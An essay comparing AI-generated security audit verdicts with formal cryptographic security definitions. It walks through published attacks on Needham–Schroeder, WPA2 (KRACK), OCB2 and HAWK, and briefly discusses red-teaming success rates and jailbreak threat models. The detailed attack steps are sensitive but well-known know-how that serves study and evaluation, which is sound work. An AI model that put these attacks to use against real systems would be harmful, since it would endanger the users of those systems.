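# Judging automated AI security audits against formal adversarial definitions

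## What an audit verdict says and what a security definition says

In an AI security audit, an AI model searches a system for weaknesses and reports the result. The system may be a program, a cryptographic proof or another AI model. The auditor's conclusion, or audit verdict, can be a specific finding, such as a bug at a certain line of code and the input that triggers it. It can also be a clean report, which lists no serious problem and which readers tend to take to mean that the system is safe. Companies and researchers now use both kinds of verdict as evidence of security.

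Cryptography has a stricter standard. A cryptographer who calls a scheme secure is expected to state what an attacker wants, what the attacker can see and do, and how much computation the attacker can use. The cryptographer must then bound the chance that any attacker within those limits succeeds. An audit verdict and a cryptographer's claim may both use the word "secure", but they rest on very different evidence.

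### Findings and clean reports

If a finding comes with a working exploit, others can check it without trusting whoever found it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used one of the company's Claude models to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, pointed out that this attack is easy to verify. The code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the scheme's designers had provided as a challenge. Anyone can run it and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages, regardless of how the model searched or how often it failed first.

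Findings without an exploit are harder to check because somebody has to read the argument. Anthropic's researchers also presented a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. That attack needs about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, so nobody can run it, and experts have to judge the analysis on paper. Green warns that models are much better at producing convincing but misleading results than real ones.

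A clean report contains no attack that a reader could run. One example shows that an attack exists, but the claim that no attack exists covers every possible attack, and a single search that found nothing is weak evidence for it. How weak depends on what the auditor looked for, how long it looked, and whether a second search would have gone differently. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, describes a test in which the same AI tool received the same prompt about the same application three times. It reported three vulnerabilities, then six, then eleven. The findings were different each time, so the later runs were not just more thorough versions of the first.

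Rogaway (2004) writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before 1982 the only source of confidence in a cryptographic scheme was that smart people had failed to find an attack. This is heuristic assurance, meaning confidence that rests on review, testing or the absence of known attacks, with no stated bound on what an attacker can achieve. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) recalls that a decade after 1982, while working at IBM, he came across an explanation of the login protocol Kerberos written as a play for two characters. Athena, a system developer, proposes a protocol, Euripides attacks it, and she goes back to work. After a number of such scenes Euripides has no more complaints, the equivalent of a clean audit report, and Kerberos is finished. Rogaway was dismayed, because cryptographers had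 learned to avoid this procedure.

### The security game

The change came in 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a definition of what it means for encryption to hide a message. An attacker who sees the encrypted text, the ciphertext, should learn at most very little more about the message than one who does not. Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent definition that is easier to use, "indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack", or IND-CPA. It is stated as a security game, a precisely specified experiment between an attacker and a system, with a rule that decides whether the attacker has won. When the sender and receiver share one secret key, the game runs as follows.

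1. An honest party, the challenger, picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages it likes and gets back the encryption of each. It can choose each message in the light of earlier answers, and it can go on asking until the end of the game.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, M₀ and M₁.
4. The challenger picks a hidden bit b, either 0 or 1, at random. It encrypts M_b and sends the attacker the ciphertext.
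5. The attacker guesses b, and wins if the guess is right.

In the public-key version the attacker receives the public key and can do the encrypting of step 2 alone.

An attacker who ignores everything and flips a coin wins half the time, so winning once means nothing. What counts is the advantage, how much more often the attacker wins than a stated baseline. For IND-CPA, as Green explains in *Why IND-CPA implies randomized encryption*, it is

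|Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|,

where the probability runs over many repetitions of the game and all the randomness in it. A coin-flipper has advantage 0. An attacker who guesses right 51% of the time has advantage 0.01, and one who is always right has 1/2, the maximum. The absolute value is there because an attacker who is always wrong has also learned the bit and need only reverse its answers. Some textbooks rescale the quantity so that the maximum is 1.

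The game can be used to detect deterministic encryption, which always gives the same ciphertext for the same message and key. *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a user who sends either "Yes" or "No", each as a single block. The attacker first asks for the encryption of "Yes", then submits "Yes" and "No" as its two messages. If the ciphertext it receives matches the earlier one, the message was "Yes"; otherwise it was "No". The attacker wins every time, so its advantage is 1/2.

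*Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) gives the practical example of "electronic codebook" mode, which encrypts a long message block by block with a deterministic cipher. This mode leaks partial information about the message even if the cipher is excellent and the attacker never learns the key. An auditor who examined only the cipher and the key length would find nothing wrong. To pass the test, encryption has to vary from one use to the next, either by mixing in fresh random bits or, with a shared key, by keeping a counter that never repeats.

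The attacker's task in this game is deliberately easy. It chooses both messages and only has to say which one was encrypted. If no attacker can do this, none can read whole messages or recover the key, since either ability would win the game. The attacker can also have any message encrypted, which may seem unrealistic. Rogaway defends being similarly generous to the attacker in the definition of a secure cipher, arguing that for basic building blocks a simple, pessimistic definition is better than a complicated, more realistic one.

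A security definition has four parts: a goal, powers, resources and a bound. In IND-CPA, the attacker's goal is to guess the hidden bit. It can obtain encryptions but not decryptions. Its resources are running time and the number of messages it can ask about. The goal, powers and resources make up the adversary model, and the bound limits the advantage of any attacker who fits that model. Leaving out a part changes the claim or makes it meaningless. Without a limit on running time, for example, an attacker could try every key, and hardly any cipher in use would count as secure.

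The definition contains no list of attacks, so the bound applies to every attacker within the limits, including those whose methods nobody has thought of. Bellare reports a case where this mattered. He and Rogaway had designed OAEP, a way of preparing a message before encrypting it with the public-key system RSA, and had given a proof that it withstands attackers who can obtain decryptions of ciphertexts of their choice. Daniel Bleichenbacher later found an attack of this type on PKCS#1, the RSA encryption standard that web browsers used. The attack did not work on OAEP, although Bellare and Rogaway had not thought of it and a checklist of attacks known when they designed OAEP could not have included it. The standard's owner switched to OAEP.

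### Reductions and what they rest on

Cryptographers can prove things about attackers nobody has imagined by using a reduction, a proof that any attacker who wins the game could be turned into a solver for a problem believed to be hard. Bellare describes a reduction as a wrapper. If someone claims to have a program P that breaks a certain protocol, the reduction gives a way to put a layer of code around P so that the combined program breaks RSA. This works whatever is inside P, so if nobody can break RSA, P cannot exist.

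The "if" introduces a hardness assumption, the unproven belief that a given problem cannot be solved efficiently. Bellare finds the usual name for this work, "provable security", somewhat misleading because the proof shows only that the protocol is secure if the assumption holds.

A reduction also loses some security, and cryptographers state the loss in one of two ways. Under the older, asymptotic approach, a scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the key length n has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below every inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on). This shows that a design is sound in principle, but an engineer can't use it to choose a key length. Concrete security gives an explicit formula for a particular scheme, and the user decides how much risk is acceptable.

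Rogaway works through an example with CBC-MAC, a method for computing a short tag that shows a message came from someone who holds the key. The attacker's goal is to forge a tag for a new message, and its advantage is the chance of succeeding. If the attacker has seen tags on q messages, each m blocks long, from a cipher with n-bit blocks, that chance is at most the insecurity of the cipher plus 2m²q²/2ⁿ. With AES, which has 128-bit blocks, and a billion one-kilobyte messages, the added term is about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is negligible in practice. With DES, an older cipher with 64-bit blocks, the same messages push the term far above 1. The proof is still valid, but the bound guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The proof also requires all messages to have the same length, and CBC-MAC is insecure when lengths vary.

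Known attacks help show how good such a bound is. Bellare reports that Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot found that CBC-MAC breaks after about 2^(n/2) messages, while the proof shows that, roughly speaking, it does not break sooner. Both the attack and the proof are needed to establish how strong CBC-MAC is.

The "insecurity of the cipher" in Rogaway's formula remains an unknown number. Nobody has proved that it is small for AES. People believe it is because AES has been a standard since 2001 and has withstood every significant attack that analysts, including those of the US National Security Agency, have tried. The proof therefore still rests on heuristic assurance, but the reduction concentrates that assurance in the cipher, so analysts can study one cipher for decades instead of studying every protocol that uses it.

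They may still be wrong about the cipher or the hard problem. Green doubts that enough people have worked on the problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for us to be certain that no good attacks remain. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics under some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed. Two days earlier, Knodel (2026) had written in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standardised scheme built on it. A concrete reduction at least lets users calculate how much of their security margin they have lost.

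### What testing can bound

Testing can also produce numbers, even when every attack fails. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for surgeons who report operations with no complications. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. The same rule applies to attacks. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

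These bounds are valid, but they shrink slowly. Reaching the 2⁻⁵⁵ of the CBC-MAC example by testing alone would take about 10¹⁷ failed attempts. A single clean report is one trial, and for n = 1 the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 95%. A clean report from one run is therefore compatible with an auditor that would report a serious problem in the same system on most other runs.

More fundamentally, the rule covers only attempts drawn independently and in the same way as those in the test. For example, a login program might let in anyone who types one particular string of twenty characters. If a tester tries a million random strings and none works, the tester can correctly conclude that a random string succeeds at most about three times in a million. But an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack after studying the defence, can read the program and get in at the first attempt. The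 million failures put no limit on this attacker's success, and another year of the same testing wouldn't either.

AI developers face the same problem with red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to see whether it misbehaves. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats such rates as estimates of a quantity that exists only relative to a probabilistic threat model, which specifies which attacks count and how testers sample them. Many red teams don't specify this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) repeats the criticism that research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, leaves its threat models implicit and values small gains in success rate over real consequences. If a thousand prompts from a fixed collection all fail, testers can put an upper limit of 0.3%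 on the success rate for prompts of that kind, but they can't infer a rate for a person who spends a week studying how the model refuses.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" in a medical study to ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Readers of a security audit that found no problems can ask much the same questions. Good answers make the audit more informative, but they still do not establish a bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

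### The case against requiring a definition

This suggests that a clean report from an AI auditor establishes a bound on what an attacker can do only if someone has stated an adversary model and shown that the bound holds for every attacker who fits it. Otherwise, the report provides only heuristic assurance, however capable the auditor. The same standard can apply to the auditor itself, as a limit on how often an attacker can get it to pass an insecure system as safe.

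One objection is that useful audits have never needed a definition. If a program lets strangers read its password file, it is broken under any reasonable adversary model, and the owner should fix it today. Definitions can also take a long time to develop. When Rogaway and Bellare studied Kerberos, they found the problem it addressed too complex to define at the time and turned to a simpler one, but organisations needed a login system in the meantime. Cryptographers themselves trust hardness assumptions because repeated attacks on them have failed, and the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI likewise describes it as best practice that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

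This seems right as a defence of findings, but it is weaker as a defence of clean reports, because the statement depends on the word "repeated". AES has had 25 years of attacks from rival experts who would have gained a great deal by breaking it. An afternoon's search by one model is a much weaker test, and several runs of the same model may miss the same flaws. A clean report from a strong auditor is still some evidence of security, but it is hard to say how much.

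The other objection is that the definitions can be wrong, and a wrong definition with a proof attached may do more harm than an honest "we found nothing". Koblitz and Menezes (2019) collect many examples in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. They divide a security proof into a description of the protocol, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself, and show failures in each. The definition may omit something that real attackers can see. In 2001 James Manger broke a version of RSA encryption with OAEP using information such as how long the system took to reject a faulty ciphertext, which the usual security games don't model.

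Bluetooth pairing shows how small the gap can be. Each device sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, and they use these points to compute a shared key. In one common mode, each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. This should expose any tampering with the exchange. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he described as a rigorous proof of security for this mode. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the mode with an attack in which someone between the devices replaces the y-coordinates of both points with zero. The displays still match because the six-digit number depends only on the x-coordinates. With probability one quarter, both devices compute the key zero, which the attacker knows.

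Lindell had treated each point as a single abstract object and computed the six-digit number from the whole point. In his version, the displays would almost certainly have differed, and the owner would have noticed. Proof-checking software such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal argument, is good at catching errors in reasoning, but the problem here was that the devices used a different protocol from the one in the proof. Green makes a related point that the value of AI-generated proofs in Lean depends heavily on how the theorem is formulated, and checking the formulation often takes a human expert.

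For some systems, it may be impossible to write a security definition. Security is easier to define for encryption, where a guess at a hidden bit is either right or wrong. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) adapt security games to language-model agents in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They hold that no algorithm can define what counts as a correct or useful answer from a general-purpose AI system. Somebody has to supply their game with a predicate, a yes-or-no test of whether an outcome is acceptable, before the game can have a winner.

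## Four analysed schemes that broke: Needham–Schroeder, WPA2, OCB2 and HAWK

Cryptographers can define the goals of encryption and authentication precisely, but a security claim can still fail in several ways. The adversary model may leave out a real attacker, or the protocol in the proof may omit a step that real devices perform. The proof may contain an error. Even a correct proof may guarantee nothing at the key sizes people use. Between 1995 and 2026, each of these failures broke a scheme that experts had analysed and judged sound.

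### Needham–Schroeder: an attacker with an account

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several protocols by which two computers on a network could establish each other's identity. One of them uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a participant's public key but only that participant can decrypt it. The full version has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and the other three do the authentication. With A as the initiator and B as the responder, these three are:

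1. A → B: {N_A, A} under B's public key
2. B → A: {N_A, N_B} under A's public key
3. A → B: {N_B} under B's public key

N_A and N_B are nonces, random numbers that A and B generate for a single run of the protocol. Only B can decrypt the first message, so A concludes that B is taking part when N_A comes back. B concludes the same about A when N_B comes back, because only A can decrypt the second message. The two can then use the nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages.

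Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder with a computer on every communication path, who can alter, copy and replay messages or send false ones. They conceded that this might seem extreme but thought it the only safe assumption. They also warned that protocols like theirs are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to reveal, and asked for techniques to verify such protocols.

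Eleven years later, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) supplied one in *A Logic of Authentication*. Their method, now called BAN logic, tracks what each participant is entitled to believe as messages arrive. The analyst rewrites every message as a logical statement, a step known as idealisation, then applies a small set of rules. One rule lets P conclude that Q once made a statement if P receives it combined with a secret that P believes only P and Q know. Another lets P conclude that Q still believes the statement if it is also fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current run.

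For the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the rules implied that A and B each know the other's public key and share secret nonces that the other accepts. The analysis exposed a weakness in the key-delivery messages, which Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco had also pointed out. Nothing in those messages shows that a public key is current, so an intruder could replay an old key whose matching private key had leaked. The analysis revealed no fault in the three core messages.

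Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that the protocol did not authenticate A to B. The intruder, I, is an ordinary user of the network with his own public key, so other users sometimes start sessions with him. The attack begins when A starts one. It interleaves a genuine run of the protocol between A and I with a false run in which I poses as A to B.

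1. A → I: {N_A, A} under I's key. A is starting a normal session with I.
2. I (as A) → B: {N_A, A} under B's key. I has opened A's message and encrypted its contents again for B.
3. B → A, but I intercepts it: {N_A, N_B} under A's key. I can't open this message.
4. I → A: the same message, still unopened. It has exactly the form that A expects from I, her own nonce followed by a new one.
5. A → I: {N_B} under I's key. A has in effect decrypted B's nonce for the intruder.
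6. I (as A) → B: {N_B} under B's key.

B now believes that A has set up a session with him, and the intruder I knows both nonces. Lowe pointed out that if B is a bank, the intruder can include the nonces in a request to transfer £1,000 from A's account to the intruder's, and B will believe the request came from A.

Nobody has broken any encryption here. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that analysts of cryptographic protocols assume perfect encryption because they are looking for attacks that bypass it.

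The attack does need a dishonest participant. If every key on the network belonged to an honest user, A would never encrypt N_A for the intruder, and step 2 would be impossible. Burrows and his co-authors allowed for hostile intruders but explicitly excluded this case, writing that they made no attempt to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal".

The exclusion affected the idealisation step of the analysis. The real third message contains only N_B. The idealised version adds A's belief that N_A is a secret she shares with B, on the grounds that A would not send the message unless she believed this. But in Lowe's attack, A sends N_B believing she shares N_A with I.

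A very similar attack appears a few pages later in the same 1989 paper. Against X.509, a draft international standard, Burrows and colleagues describe an intruder C who gets A to start a session with C, then uses A's signed reply to convince B that an old message from A is new. They suggested putting B's name into A's last message. Lowe's repair for Needham–Schroeder uses the same idea and changes one line, the second message:

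B → A: {B, N_A, N_B} under A's key

When I forwards this message, A expects to see I's name, finds B's and stops.

In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the repaired protocol was safe. A year later, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* described how he had used a model checker called FDR. A model checker explores every sequence of events that a formally described system allows. Lowe wrote A, B and the intruder as small interacting processes. He gave the intruder general abilities instead of a list of attacks. It could intercept any message, decrypt anything encrypted under its own key, build new messages from nonces it knew, and replay messages it could not read. The requirement was that B should commit to a session with A only if A had started a run with B. FDR returned the attack above as a sequence of eight events that violated this requirement. The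 corresponding requirement for A held, so A was never deceived about B.

FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol. But Lowe had tested a system with one initiator and one responder, each limited to a single run, and an attack might have needed a larger system. He therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. He also listed the proof's assumptions, including that an intruder can't cut up an encrypted message and replay part of it. Cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages, sometimes allows this, and the proof then doesn't apply. Earlier proofs of the repaired protocol relied on idealised encryption, but Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, gave one that holds for real encryption schemes with their own security proofs.

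Lowe called the 1989 analysis "an incorrect proof". That seems a little harsh, since the analysis explicitly excluded dishonest participants. But the protocol was meant to let people on a large network check whom they were dealing with, and nobody can promise that everyone on such a network is honest.

### WPA2: a key installed twice

In the next case, WPA2, the model left out something that honest devices do. WPA2 is a Wi-Fi security standard from 2004. A device that joins a WPA2 network runs a "four-way handshake" with the access point. Both sides already hold a master key, which on a home network comes from the password. They exchange nonces, compute a fresh session key from the nonces and the master key, and confirm to each other that they have it. In 2005 Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* that the session key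 stays secret and that the two sides agree on whom they are talking to.

Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack called KRACK in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. It exploits a precaution against lost radio messages. The access point sends the third handshake message, and the device replies with the fourth and installs the session key, meaning it starts using the key to encrypt data. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point resends the third. When the device receives the third message again, it reinstalls the same key, which resets the counter that numbers its packets. An attacker positioned between the two can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

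The reset matters because of how WPA2 encrypts. The device combines the session key with the packet number to produce a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, and adds it to the packet bit by bit. The symbol ⊕ stands for this addition, in which any string added to itself cancels out. If the counter returns to an earlier value, two packets P₁ and P₂ get the same keystream S, and

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

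An attacker who knows or guesses one packet can then read the other, and much network traffic is easy to guess. The attack was worse on some Linux and Android devices, because their software erased the session key from memory after first installing it and so installed an all-zero key the second time.

KRACK reveals neither the password nor the original session key, so the 2005 theorem is still true, as Vanhoef and Piessens themselves pointed out. The proof's model covered the handshake up to the point where both sides have the key, but not when or how often a device installs the key.

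WPA2's main encryption mode had a proof too, which Jakob Jonsson published in 2002. The proof assumes that no packet number repeats under the same key. The handshake had to ensure this, but the handshake proof did not cover it. Both proofs were correct, so checking each one for errors would not have revealed the gap.

Manufacturers issued updates with a small repair that stops devices from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal model of WPA2 that includes key installation, packet counters and retransmission, and proved that the repair prevents these attacks.

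### OCB2: an error in the proof

The attack on OCB2 wins the same game that its designer used in the security proof, so this failure did not come from a gap between model and practice. OCB2 is a way of using a block cipher such as AES to encrypt long messages and attach a tag that exposes tampering. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. In the forgery game, the attacker obtains encryptions of messages of its choice, then wins if it can produce a new ciphertext and tag that the receiver accepts. According to the proof, the attacker's chance of winning is negligible as long as the cipher is good. In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to win every time after asking for a single encryption.

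Their attack needs only a little algebra. E denotes the cipher under the secret key. The sender encrypts a nonce to get a secret value L, then derives an offset for each block: 2L for the first, 4L for the second and so on. This multiplication treats ⊕ as addition, so 3 × 2L equals 4L ⊕ 2L. For a message of complete 128-bit blocks with no extra data attached, the sender then does three things.

- Every block M except the last becomes E(M ⊕ offset) ⊕ offset.
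- The last block becomes M ⊕ E(len ⊕ offset), where len is a fixed code for the block's length.
- The tag is E(Σ ⊕ 3 × last offset), where Σ is the sum of all the message blocks.

The attacker asks for the encryption of a two-block message whose first block, M₁, equals len and whose second block, M₂, can be anything. The attacker receives C₁ and C₂ with a tag and discards the tag. The attacker then sends the receiver the one-block ciphertext C₁ ⊕ len under the same nonce, with M₂ ⊕ C₂ as its tag, and the receiver accepts it.

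1. The receiver treats the single block as a last block with offset 2L, and so computes E(len ⊕ 2L). Because M₁ was len, this value equals C₁ ⊕ 2L.
2. Adding it to the ciphertext C₁ ⊕ len gives the decrypted message, len ⊕ 2L.
3. The correct tag for this message is E(len ⊕ 2L ⊕ 3 × 2L). Since 3 × 2L is 4L ⊕ 2L, the two copies of 2L cancel, leaving E(len ⊕ 4L).
4. The sender used exactly this value to hide M₂ in the original message, so it equals M₂ ⊕ C₂, the tag that the attacker supplied.

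The attack works with any cipher E, even a perfect one. Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata soon extended it to recover message contents if the attacker can also submit altered ciphertexts for decryption. The four published their results together in 2019 as *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*.

They traced the error to a condition in the proof. OCB2 uses the cipher in two ways. For ordinary blocks it adds an offset on both sides of the cipher, and for the last block it adds one on only one side. Rogaway had proved that both uses are safe, but only if no offset is used in both ways. The forgery breaks this condition because the offset 2L is used for an ordinary block in the sender's message and for a last block in the attacker's. The proof for the complete scheme relied on the earlier result but did not address the possibility that the condition could fail.

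Nobody publicly reported the error for 14 years. For nine of those years, OCB2 was in an international standard, from which ISO has since removed it. The earlier OCB1 and later OCB3 do not have the flaw.

### HAWK: key sizes that the proof did not cover

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published an attack on the signature scheme HAWK that they had found with Claude Mythos Preview. A team that included Léo Ducas, of Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, had designed HAWK to resist quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) reported that NIST advanced nine schemes to the third round on 14 May 2026, and that HAWK was the only one based on lattices. HAWK had a security proof, but its designers did not use the proof to choose its key sizes.

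A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. HAWK disguises a very simple lattice with a secret transformation. The secret key is a matrix B and the public key is the product Q = B\*B, where B\* is a transposed and conjugated copy of B. An attacker who finds any matrix with the same product can forge signatures. The best attacks search for unusually short vectors in the lattice, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions they must search at once.

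HAWK's designers had also reduced signature forgery to a new problem, the "one more shortest vector problem" or omSVP. The attacker receives many short vectors and has to produce another that isn't a trivial variation of those. The definition has to list the trivial variations. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Rank-2 Module-LIP with Symplectic Automorphisms*, found a symmetry of the lattice that was not on the list and that let anyone easily turn an old short vector into a new one. This invalidated the assumption that omSVP is hard but produced no attack on HAWK itself, and the designers added the symmetry to the list.

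Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, showed that finding another symmetry would roughly halve HAWK's bits of security, since an attacker could then recover the key by searching a lattice with half as many dimensions. They took this as evidence that such symmetries are hard to find, but added that HAWK's underlying problem might equally well be easier than people assumed.

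The second possibility proved correct. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis describe the attack they developed with the model at Anthropic. Here n is the size parameter, which is 512 for HAWK-512. The entries of B are built from powers of a number ζ. The attack uses the symmetry τ, which replaces ζ with −ζ, whereas earlier work used the one that replaces ζ with its complex conjugate. The new attack targets the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), which relates the secret key to its image under τ.

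1. The attacker does not know B, but V satisfies a set of linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The integer solutions form a lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the lattice in earlier attacks, and V is among its shortest vectors.
2. An algorithm that Ducas himself had published finds all the shortest vectors of this lattice by searching only n/2 + 1 dimensions at a time.
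3. V supplies the missing symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles turns it into a working key.

| Version | Dimensions searched, before | After | Estimated cost, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for the two larger versions are the numbers of logic gates an attack needs, as calculated by Straznickas and Weis. Those for HAWK-256, the small challenge version, come from Anthropic. Anthropic summed up the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which describes the search dimensions fairly well but overstates the loss of security in the versions meant for use. HAWK-512 lost 42 of its 150 bits, so an attack takes about four trillion times less computation, which is still far too much to carry out. But the proposed key sizes were now too small, because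 HAWK-512 no longer reached NIST's lowest security category, which corresponds to about 2¹⁴³ gates, and HAWK-1024 no longer reached the highest, about 2²⁷².

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One AI agent rejected the central idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work. Recovering a HAWK-256 key takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

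Anthropic's researchers told the designers in June, before publication, and the HAWK team later withdrew the scheme from the competition. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Ducas as saying that HAWK was "not completely broken". It can still be secure with larger keys, but would then be too inefficient to compete. The designers had knowingly pushed for efficiency and, in his words, "went one step too far".

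The attack undermined the choice of parameters but left the reduction to omSVP intact. That reduction had never protected the real scheme, because at HAWK's actual key sizes it leads to a version of omSVP that is trivial to solve, as Van Gent and Pulles had already pointed out. Much larger keys would have given the proof some force, but HAWK would have lost the compactness that made it attractive. The designers therefore set the key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks would need. The broader assumption, that recovering a key takes exponential time, also survived, because the new attack is still exponential.

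The attack thus hit the parameters, though that description is slightly generous. Choosing those parameters meant assuming that nobody could attack HAWK-512 with fewer than about 2¹⁴³ gates. That assumption was false, and it was the one users would have depended on.

*Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that recovers the key in polynomial time if four unproven statements about numbers hold. If they do, the general assumption also fails, and larger keys would not make HAWK secure. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refutes the specification's claim that HAWK has a group of extra security properties. In several of the games that define these properties, the attacker may register a public key of its own choosing, and HAWK's verification software barely checks such keys. As in Lowe's attack, the attacker is a legitimate participant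 in the system.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the near misses were a better guide to its prospects than the length of that review. Ducas counts three or four earlier attacks that "came very close". Van Gent thinks in retrospect that only one modest step was missing, and a human researcher reached similar results later in the same week. NIST had also seen open questions about HAWK. In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quotes its statement that a primary challenge for HAWK and one other candidate would be "a more complete understanding of their relatively novel security assumptions".

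### What the failures say about provable security

Koblitz and Menezes had been making a general case against relying on such proofs since 2004, when they circulated *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. They preferred the term "reductionist security arguments" because the word "proof" suggests certainty even where a reduction guarantees little at practical key sizes.

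One of their examples was OAEP, the RSA padding scheme that withstood Bleichenbacher's attack. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that its seven-year-old proof did not establish the strong form of security people had credited it with. Other cryptographers found a new proof that works for RSA.

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, replied in 2006 with the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*. He wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim. In his view, Koblitz and Menezes misunderstood what theoretical research in cryptography does. He argued that rigorous analysis is not discredited because some authors make mistakes or some readers take a theorem to mean more than it does.

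OCB2 is the hardest of the four cases for Goldreich. He could correctly answer that a mistaken proof is not a proof, but that would not have helped anyone at ISO in 2009. They had a published argument by a respected cryptographer, and the only practical way to tell whether it was valid was to check it line by line. Until somebody does that, people trust a published proof partly because nobody has reported an error, which is heuristic assurance. Machine-checked proofs are one response, though verified software has had errors too.

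Needham–Schroeder and WPA2 support Koblitz and Menezes's view of how people read proofs. In both cases, the analysts had studied a narrower question than the one users cared about, and calling the protocols "secure" obscured the difference. But the later work supports Goldreich, because better formal models supplied the remedy in both cases. Lowe found the Needham–Schroeder flaw with a model checker after formally describing the intruder as a user with a key, and in 2020 researchers closed the gap in the old WPA2 proof by adding key installation to the model. It is hard to see how a less formal analysis would have done the same, since Needham–Schroeder had been public for 17 years before Lowe's attack.

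HAWK is awkward for both sides. Its reduction becomes trivial at the real key sizes, which is the kind of result Koblitz and Menezes complain about, and van Gent and Pulles defend it only as showing that the design is sound. But the designers chose their keys using expert judgement about known attacks, which is what remains without proofs, rather than the reduction. That judgement was wrong by 42 bits for HAWK-512 and by 106 bits for HAWK-1024.

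These four schemes were chosen because they broke, so they don't show how often proofs fail. The collection of failures that Koblitz and Menezes assembled has the same limitation. A fair estimate would also have to count the proved schemes that have held up, and compare proved schemes with schemes of similar age that never had a proof.

The cases do show that precise claims help people work out which security properties still hold after an attack. Lowe could say that the original Needham–Schroeder protocol still authenticated the responder. The OCB2 attackers could identify the condition that had failed and check that OCB1 and OCB3 met it. After KRACK, engineers kept the WPA2 handshake and changed only the rule for installing keys, because He and colleagues had already proved that the handshake kept the key secret.

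## Certificates issued by procedure: Infineon's chips and Delve's reports

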